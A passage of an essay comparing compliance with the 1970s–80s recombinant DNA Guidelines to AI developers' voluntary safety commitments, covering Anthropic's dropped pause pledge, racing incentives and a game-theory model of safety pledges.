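The first was that the RAC didn't know enough about manufacturing. It began reviewing production plans in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. In March 1980 its members were unsure which safety regulations already applied to drug companies' ordinary fermentation tanks. Irving Johnson similarly thought that too few people at Asilomar understood large-scale production. He concluded that the resulting rules were too strict, whereas the Office worried that the RAC might miss something.

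The second and third reasons came from the protection of trade secrets. A company could use the preliminary review to withhold important information, even if the department disagreed that the information was a trade secret. Some RAC members also disliked closed sessions so much that they stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise when it was discussing industry.

Another case in the study shows why both problems mattered. An unnamed applicant wanted to use DNA from a species that could make a potent nerve toxin, but the application didn't mention the toxin. One RAC member happened to know the species and told the others, and the committee turned the application down. It might have missed the danger if that member had been absent or if the applicant had been able to keep the species' name secret.

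The last two reasons were that NIH did little monitoring after approving a project and could not penalize a company it found breaking the rules.

The Office considered the shortage of fermentation expertise the most serious of these problems. That makes sense if the question is whether the RAC gave good advice. But the lack of monitoring matters more for judging whether companies kept their word, because even an expert committee can approve a sound plan without knowing whether the company follows it.

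### Who broke the rules, and who noticed

The Office knew of three violations of the Guidelines in all, and judged that none had threatened health or the environment. It didn't name the people responsible, but they cannot have been companies, given its finding about industry. NIH attributed the first two violations to misunderstandings of the rules. One of these was probably the breach by a university team in San Francisco during the race to clone the insulin gene. NIH was still investigating the third, in which the scientist's own graduate students seem to have been the first to ask questions. One press report the Office cites on this case, from September 1980, has a headline about a forced resignation.

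Another case probably came too late to be included. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in Italy and Israel. Walters recounts that an NIH committee found he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of getting new ones for three years.

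Universities also showed signs of carelessness that were never officially treated as violations. The science writer Janet Hopson saw sloppy procedures while working in a university laboratory for three months in 1976. Among the younger scientists, she wrote, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." A 1978 Senate report concluded that most researchers had probably followed the Guidelines conscientiously, but that others had clearly relied on their own judgement of what was safe.

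Industry's clean record may mean that companies were more careful than universities, as Grace concluded. Lilly had long experience of keeping microbes in tanks, while many molecular biologists had never learned to handle them safely. But we know about the universities' lapses largely because people were in a position to see them. Hopson could write about what she saw, and the graduate students could raise their doubts. Company laboratories were more private, and their employees had more to lose by complaining, so lapses there were less likely to become known.

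NIH could not easily find out for itself. Even in universities, it relied mainly on scientists and their institutions to report their own problems. Until November 1980, it also required institutions to submit a document for the experiments that seemed riskiest, describing the work and certifying that it followed the Guidelines. NIH then abolished this document, which ended nearly all central monitoring of experiments, though it kept some monitoring of large-scale production.

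The Office would not draw a firm conclusion about compliance with the Guidelines as a whole. It said the small number of reported violations could mean that the system was working, or that people were failing to discover or report violations.

I would consider companies' production separately from their research. If a drug company had grown recombinant bacteria in large tanks without permission, there was a fair chance someone would have found out. The equipment was hard to hide, federal health and safety researchers had visited several manufacturers, and the FDA would eventually examine the product. The absence of reported violations is therefore moderately good evidence that drug companies respected the 10-litre limit, and Lilly's dated approvals strengthen it.

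It is much weaker evidence about laboratory work. If a company scientist had cloned a gene at P2 when the Guidelines called for P3, probably only colleagues and perhaps the company's own biosafety committee would have noticed. The Office also worried that companies yet to enter the field might be more inclined to take shortcuts, because they would be trying to catch up and would not have been through the years when legislation had seemed inevitable. The good behaviour of Lilly and Genentech is little evidence of how these later entrants would behave.

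Nobody had a complete list of the companies involved. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required anyone not bound by the Guidelines to tell the government about their genetic engineering work. This would have shown how many companies there were and what they were doing, though it would not have made them follow the rules. Judith Johnson records that Congress took no action on the bill.

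## What AI developers have done with their commitments

AI companies made their safety promises in public, so anyone can see which firms took part and what each one promised. Several groups of researchers have compared the promises with what the companies later published. The leading developers did many of the things they had promised, but four of them have weakened the promise that matters most for a pause, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

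### The White House commitments

Eight more companies joined the original seven White House signatories in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, which included testing models, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

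In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company tests its models internally and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

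OpenAI scored highest, with a yes on 25 of the 30 questions (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent in the published version's results section and 54 in its abstract. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had had at least fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so promises about protecting models hardly apply to them. Frontier developers did better than the overall average, with Anthropic scoring 80 per cent, Google 77 and Meta 67.

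The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with a yes on two of the three questions.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company got a yes only if the researchers found a public document from the company showing that it had kept that part of the promise. A no could mean that the company had broken the promise, or that it had kept it and published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of how they guard their weights, since those details might help a thief. The 17 per cent shows that outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the weights are safe, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on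 the promise, but it does not prove that the companies left their models unguarded.

The method could also overstate compliance. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the sixteen made no models that produce either. All sixteen got a yes for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Meta got a yes for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments.

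The Office of Technology Assessment had looked for violations in biotechnology, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of compliance and gave no credit where they found none. A company that published nothing would have had a clean record under the first method and a score of zero under the second. The average of 53 per cent therefore doesn't show that AI companies keep their commitments less often than biotechnology companies did. Genentech might also have scored badly if someone had asked in 1980 for published proof of its containment practices.

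There is a little evidence about how the companies behaved. A year after the first companies signed, the news site Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people for reporting flaws but excluded tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's safety tests of its GPT-4o model took a week, and a whistleblower from the company had told the *Washington Post* that it planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

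Wang and colleagues nevertheless scored OpenAI "yes" on internal testing. They checked whether the company had published evidence of tests, but could not see whether it had rushed them. Outsiders learned of the problem because someone inside the company disclosed it, as had happened at university laboratories in the 1970s.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Anyone can check whether a framework exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including all the leading American developers.

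Eight signatories, two-fifths of the total, had not done so, although the promise required little more than writing a document and putting it online. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier list, notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI running on its devices. The other six were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and three Chinese companies.

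The other Seoul promise was much more demanding. Companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stayed too high, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all promised in Seoul to stop development if necessary, but they did not state in their frameworks when they would.

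Even where a framework mentions stopping, the wording often leaves the company free to continue. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Low scores are unsurprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that most companies could have promised more.

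Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and left the final decision to their executives. Seven of the twelve did not commit to having internal auditors check whether they were following the framework. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company's actual practice might be better or worse than its score.

They also compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Both companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

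| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It may show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | A model is dangerous if it greatly speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–24 pace | The same threshold, without a figure |
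| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Names three internal councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | No provision about competitors' risks | It may justify a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose |

These changes are better evidence than the scores because readers can compare the two public versions. They could still have innocent explanations, since a company might simplify its public document while tightening its private procedures, or find that an early threshold was badly chosen. Outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened unless the company publishes an explanation.

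Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Five of the nine companies had safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, still had none, although both had signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

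The Future of Life Institute is hardly neutral, having campaigned for a pause in 2023, and it acknowledges that it had to trust companies' reports about themselves. Its finding about the pledges is more reliable than its grades because it concerns published wording. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further in the institute's online summary, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The documents show that companies have allowed themselves to do that, but not that any company intends to.

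### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This conditional pause would last until safeguards caught up.

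Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider, so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

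Anthropic did keep the part of the policy that came into force. It was unsure whether some of its models had crossed a danger threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards. These took effect in May 2025 and included programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company considered the cost reasonable. Of the developers' actions, this most resembles what Eli Lilly did, since Anthropic accepted extra work and expense under a rule that nobody could enforce.

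On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. But it moved the more demanding future measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

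Anthropic (2026) gave unclear test results as one reason for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

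Another reason was that Anthropic could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had foreseen this difficulty in 2023 and hoped governments would step in by the time it mattered. Instead, it wrote, governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness.

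Competition was probably the most important reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

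That last argument applies to any conditional pause in which the developer decides whether the condition has been met. It is a good reason to have someone else decide, but Anthropic removed the pause commitment instead.

### The dispute over the change

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. On their view, Anthropic had gained trust, and perhaps staff and customers, by making a promise that it withdrew when competition made it hard to keep. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to hold back is of little use if it lasts only until a rival goes ahead.

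Williams and Freund reacted similarly at first but came to a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind when the time came to pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to play down the risk its models added. They also valued the new risk reports, particularly because these cover some models the company uses only internally.

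They still had serious criticisms. Breaking a promise to pause would have been a scandal, they argued, but a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway will attract much less attention. Under the new arrangements, Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework." It could also have kept more binding promises, such as requiring its board to approve the release of especially capable models. And if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

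They said they were less worried than other people about losing the commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This is especially discouraging for voluntary pauses, because if sympathetic experts expected the promise to fail, rival companies probably did too and had little reason to hold back in return.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic isn't solely to blame for this, because in 2025 Google DeepMind had already made allowances for competitors' behaviour.

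The argument revived on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They said the company had used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges," and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company." The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

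Anthropic announced the February change and explained its reasons at length, so "quietly" is unfair. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained revisions at other companies. The broader charge is harder to answer, since Anthropic did weaken the pledge while continuing to build more powerful models.

The signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also include "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of an entrepreneur known for wanting AI to advance faster. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. People with such different views on AI can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, but they would probably disagree about what it should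 have done instead.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently hold back a release without having promised to. But the 2023 policy covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end a self-imposed pause whenever it likes.

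### Who writes the rules

Eli Lilly and Anthropic each came to think a safety rule they had accepted was unreasonable. Lilly could not change the 10-litre limit, so it applied for permission to exceed it and waited. Anthropic decided its promise to pause no longer made sense and published a new policy without it.

This is partly why people disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. A company that writes its own rules can usually avoid breaking them by changing them first. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the higher capability levels, so nobody can point to a day when it should have paused and didn't. If Lilly had filled a larger tank without permission, by contrast, it would have violated the Guidelines, and anyone who found out could have said so.

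The Guidelines also set the same limits for everyone. Lilly could not justify a larger tank by pointing out that a rival was already using one. Several AI frameworks allow this reasoning. Google DeepMind can take competitors' risks into account, and Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any commitment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both are probably right, which is a reason to have one set of rules that no single company can loosen.

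The reasonable arguments for letting developers write the rules mainly support taking their advice and revising the rules often. NIH did both and still made the final decision. One argument is that developers know their systems best, whereas the RAC at first knew too little about manufacturing. Another is that early AI frameworks had to deal with models that did not yet exist. Stelling and colleagues also accept that flexible documents may help companies learn.

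NIH was not fully independent, since scientists and companies had helped to shape its rules, and it did little to check compliance. It still had a limited advantage over the present arrangement for AI, because a company that wanted a looser rule had to explain why to people who would not profit from the decision.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including European law and American rules for medical devices, and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Some developers now promise yearly checks by outsiders. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promises an audit of whether it follows its framework, and Anthropic promises a review of whether it has followed its main procedures. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. These measures make it harder for a company to ignore its framework,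 but the company can still rewrite it.

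## What compliance cost, and what delay cost in a race

Following a safety rule costs a company money for equipment, staff and paperwork. It can also delay the company's work, which matters more if a rival uses that time to get ahead. Drug companies in the 1970s found the expense a fairly small burden. Delay was more serious, and one university laboratory broke the rules when following them would have meant waiting about two months. AI developers also say less about the expense of safeguards than about the danger of falling behind.

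### Equipment, staff and paperwork

A drug company that grows microbes in tanks has to keep the tanks sealed anyway, because a stray microbe can spoil a batch. In 1980, NIH recommended similar measures for large-scale work to stop engineered microbes from escaping. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore thought that drug companies, at least, would not find them too burdensome. A chemical or food company with less experience of sterile production would presumably have had to buy more equipment.

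The match was imperfect even for drug companies. Lilly's negative-pressure fermenter kept the bacteria in but raised the risk of contaminating the insulin.

The public argument about recombinant DNA came before most companies had invested much in it, so they could design containment into their plants, which cost less than adding it later. Frontier AI developers were already selling models when they wrote their first safety frameworks, and they have to add new safeguards to systems that people use every day.

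Some drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment facilities, though the Office did not say which companies or how much time. They also had to apply to NIH again whenever they scaled up a project.

The burden on laboratory work shrank quickly. In 1976 a local biosafety committee and an NIH office both had to review every permitted experiment before it began. By the end of 1980, scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and fewer than 15 per cent needed the local committee's approval in advance. Most committees met once a month, so a scientist who needed approval might lose a few weeks. A company that entered the field in 1980 volunteered to follow much less burdensome rules than those scientists had faced in 1977.

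Even Lilly's four-month wait in 1979 for NIH's permission to use a larger tank may have set it back very little, because other necessary work was still going on. Genentech's scientists spent much of that year getting the bacteria to produce more insulin, as Stern recounts in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). Lilly began building pilot plants only when the yields were high enough, and it would then need the FDA's approval before it could sell anything.

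### The insulin race

Waiting was a greater disadvantage when several groups were competing to do the same thing first. Between 1976 and 1978, three main groups were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin: Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, a joint group from the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech.

The university groups wanted to learn how natural genes work, so they took messenger RNA, the working copy a cell makes of a gene, from the pancreas and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Genentech mainly wanted a product. Its partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles were building a synthetic gene, which was good enough for making a product but would reveal little about the natural gene.

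Both universities practised on rat insulin first. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began cloning the rat gene with the plasmid pBR322. The RAC had approved this plasmid, but NIH had not yet certified it, and researchers could not use a plasmid without both approval and certification.

Accounts differ on what the laboratory did after learning of the breach. Stern writes that the work stopped once someone told Rutter. According to Yi, the researchers discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones and showed that one contained the insulin sequence. They eventually destroyed the clones. Yi's version deserves more weight because it draws on a report about the episode sent to NIH the following January.

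About two months after the work stopped, by Stern's account, NIH certified a different plasmid. The group repeated the experiment with it and announced its success at a press conference. Its paper in *Science* didn't mention the earlier attempt, which became widely known only when the same journal reported it months later. The researchers had finished the published experiment within three weeks of the certification, which raised suspicions that they had not done it as described.

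Ullrich may have thought that approval was enough. That would excuse the work in January, but not the work after 4 February. Harvard was known to have better source material, so the UCSF group had reason to fear that waiting would lose it the race. It went ahead even though the rules were binding on the university and NIH could have cut off its money. The science writer Janet Hopson also saw young scientists treating the rules casually in a laboratory that Yi identifies as Boyer's at UCSF. They too were racing to clone the insulin gene.

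The natural human gene was harder, because the work needed a P4 laboratory and most of the suitable ones belonged to the military. Gilbert and three colleagues got a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip. Their source material became contaminated while they were preparing to travel, but they discovered this only after doing much of the work, when they had no time to start again.

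Lilly, which had just agreed to fund the UCSF group, arranged for Ullrich to work at one of its facilities in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. His material became contaminated on the way there. Lilly doesn't seem to have broken any rule by moving the work, but the move makes its patience over the 10-litre limit look a little less impressive. A company can obey the rules of every country it works in and still take its experiments to the country with the loosest ones.

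Genentech's team succeeded at City of Hope on 24 August 1978. Its synthetic gene was subject to lighter rules, but accounts differ on why. Stern writes that the Guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. Yansura's explanation, that the gene counted as non-human DNA, seems more likely, because the team still had to splice the gene into a plasmid and put it into bacteria, and Stern also says that Genentech had to take minimal precautions. Either way, Genentech could clone the gene in a leased warehouse, while Harvard needed a military laboratory.

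Avoiding the rules was part of the reason for choosing a synthetic gene. Yi reports that Boyer was reluctant to work in a P4 facility, and quotes Arthur Riggs of City of Hope, who recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan." But the method had also become much more practical, because Riggs's colleague Keiichi Itakura had cut the time needed to make a gene from years to weeks.

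Yi argues that the race might have ended differently if Asilomar had never happened. This is plausible because both university groups lost their material on trips they made because of the rules. But the contamination was also bad luck, and Stern thinks a successful month at Porton Down would only have brought Harvard roughly level with Genentech. Ullrich would have been too late even if everything in France had gone well. Genentech had also worked out how to separate the insulin from the bacterial protein attached to it, so it was closer to a product it could sell.

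Winning was worth a lot to Genentech. Lilly signed a contract with the company soon afterwards, and by 1995 their insulin made up more than 60 per cent of American sales. Biogen tried again in 1981 with Novo, the world's second-largest insulin maker, but had only partial success.

The race is weak evidence that a company will accept a long delay, because Genentech found a way to avoid one. It does show that how much a safety rule burdens a company depends on its alternatives. Genentech's method was safer by the standards of the time and also faster. AI developers would be in a similar position if they could build an equally useful model in a way that their safety rules treated as low-risk.

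### Hepatitis B and the rules abroad

The longest delay on record in this period concerned the hepatitis B virus. Two European groups gained a lead of about a year while the American rules prohibited cloning it. The Office of Technology Assessment cited this as one of its few examples of the Guidelines putting American companies at a disadvantage. Another example was that some European companies could clone genes in certain species of bacteria under conditions that the American rules forbade. The Office admitted that its information was scanty, and it didn't estimate the value of the year's lead.

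Such gaps would probably have been more common if other countries had had no rules for the research. A July 1979 survey lists 28 countries that had guidelines or were using another country's. More than half had adapted the American rules. France, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union also had a 10-litre limit. Foreign rules were stricter in some ways. The British and Dutch definitions covered synthetic DNA, for example, so a British company in Genentech's position would have had to notify the authorities about its insulin gene.

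The Office compared six countries more closely in 1984, in a chapter titled *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*. It found that their rules were similar because scientists from around the world had helped to develop them and most governments had followed the American lead. The differences that mattered most to companies were in the rules for large-volume cultures.

| Country | Whose research the rules formally covered | Treatment of large cultures |
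|---|---|---|
| United States | Government-funded | Review by the company's own biosafety committee |
| Japan | Government-funded | Government permission above 20 litres, which was hard to get |
| Britain | Everyone's | Case-by-case review by a national advisory group |
| France | Government-funded | Outside the rules, but apparently reviewed case by case |
| West Germany | Everyone's | Not mentioned in the rules |
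| Switzerland | Everyone's | No special approval |

Japan had the strictest rules. Only six companies had permission for large-scale work, although the government was about to relax that restriction. Japan also limited which organisms scientists could use as hosts, which the Office thought might block commercially promising research. Britain let scientists make insulin and interferon, a protein that cells use against viruses, at a lower containment level than the United States did.

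Private companies in the United States, Japan and France could legally have ignored the rules. The Office thought this advantage over companies elsewhere was "probably illusory," because industry believed that complying was in its own interest and nobody had publicised a violation. The second reason is weak, because few people could see inside a company laboratory. The Office also compared countries mainly by their written rules, and warned that foreign officials had more discretion than American ones in enforcing them.

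Similar rules abroad made it less likely that a careful American company would lose to a careless foreign one. They did not help much if the company was working on the one virus that its own government had banned. Similar rules were still an advantage that AI developers now lack, because developers in the same country follow different frameworks and no international agreement limits how fast anyone can go.

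### What AI developers stand to lose

The direct cost of AI safety work varies widely. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The expense is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, and letting outsiders see confidential work is probably the greater sacrifice.

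Some safeguards cost more but are still affordable, as Anthropic found with its screening programs. But if RAND is right, no company can yet protect its model weights against the most capable governments at any price. Biotechnology had no real equivalent, because even a P4 laboratory, though expensive and hard to find, was something people knew how to build.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging a developer's claim that a precaution would cost too much. Testing need not take long, at least as OpenAI did it for GPT-4o. A week of testing adds little delay unless it reveals something that requires months of further work.

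Developers fear those months of delay. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that development should slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Amodei's plan, in which companies would first admit outside evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

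Any of these companies could have slowed down alone that week. Except for the evaluators, the proposals depended on others acting too. ABC News lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose the country's lead over China.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them an obvious reason not to announce that their next products would be late. OpenAI said it would hold off on a listing in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, so it was apparently willing to wait to raise a large sum. But a share sale is easier to postpone than a model, because delaying the sale doesn't give rivals time to take the company's customers.

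How much a developer loses by delaying depends on the size of its lead and on whether its rivals slow down too. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If only the leader stops, the other catches up in six months. If only the leader halves its speed, the other catches up in a year. If both halve their speed, the leader stays ahead, and the other needs a year to reach where the leader is today.

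This is why Amodei could argue that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The argument works if China also slows down, and Amodei compared a slowdown by both countries to Cold War treaties that limited both sides' missiles. He thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement between rival governments to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

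Evidence about China's position supports arguments both for and against a pause. By Abiri's figures, Chinese models had come within two per cent of American ones on performance. A difference in test scores doesn't convert neatly into months, but it suggests that American companies could soon lose their lead if they paused alone. It also suggests that the lead is small and hard to keep, so they gain less by rushing. This second argument is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. Developers who expect this have the strongest reason to fear even a short delay.

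### When a safety pledge beats racing

Game theory can make this fear more precise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. A developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together.

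The researchers put 100 such developers in a simulated population, where they met in pairs and tended to copy whoever was doing better. When the prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- The group does better if everyone takes precautions when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.
- Developers left to themselves tend to take precautions only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

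In the model, if skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 per cent and 78 per cent. Between them, developers would all be better off if they were all careful, but most race anyway. Above 78 per cent, the danger is so great that they become careful without outside pressure. Below 33 per cent, racing is better even for the group, because getting the prize sooner outweighs the risk of losing it.

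Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and the prize is worth 100 to a developer working at the careful speed. The model measures winnings per unit of time, so a developer that finishes one and a half times as fast earns the prize at one and a half times the rate. Leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way, one developer can expect:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
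| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

Skipping precautions pays better whatever the rival does. Yet if both developers reason this way, each gets 37.5 when it could have had 50.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge before the race to be careful. The pledge took effect only if both developers made it. A developer could refuse the pledge and race without any penalty, or make the pledge and break it. At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful type of developer made the pledge, kept it, and punished a partner that broke it. If the other developer refused to pledge, this type raced too.

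That last feature helps explain why the pledge could survive. A developer gained no advantage by refusing it, because its rival would not hold back alone. Several AI frameworks contain a similar exception for competitors' behaviour, which critics regard as a weakness. The model suggests some exception of this kind may be necessary. But each developer in the model knows whether its rival has agreed, whereas an AI company decides for itself whether a competitor's conduct justifies using the exception.

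Punishment mattered in the model because some developers made the pledge only to exploit careful partners. Punishing an offender slowed both the offender and the punisher. Pledges worked well when punishment cut the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's by only 0.3. When it slowed both equally, some of the cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although weaker penalties again produced less safety.

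They also compared pledges with a rule that punished everyone who skipped precautions. When the risk was low, the rule suppressed fast development that would have benefited the group. Pledges avoided this because developers could openly decline them. Nobody had to know the true risk in advance, which makes pledges attractive for a new technology. Recombinant DNA turned out to be low-risk, but nobody could have proved that in 1976.

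Real AI commitments lack much of what makes the pledge work. A developer cannot make a rival slow down for breaking its word, although it can try to damage the rival's reputation, which Han and colleagues suggest as a possible sanction. They also suggest legally enforceable contracts. Developers in the model always find out when a partner has cheated, whereas outsiders often cannot tell what an AI company has done. The modelled developers also cannot withdraw a pledge halfway through the race, but Anthropic did so in February 2026.

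The model also leaves out harm to other people, since the only loss in a disaster is the reckless developer's winnings. If a disaster could also injure the public, society would want precautions at much lower levels of risk, while the developer's own reasons for taking them might hardly change. The range in which voluntary restraint fails would then be wider than the thresholds suggest.

### Safety work that protects the product

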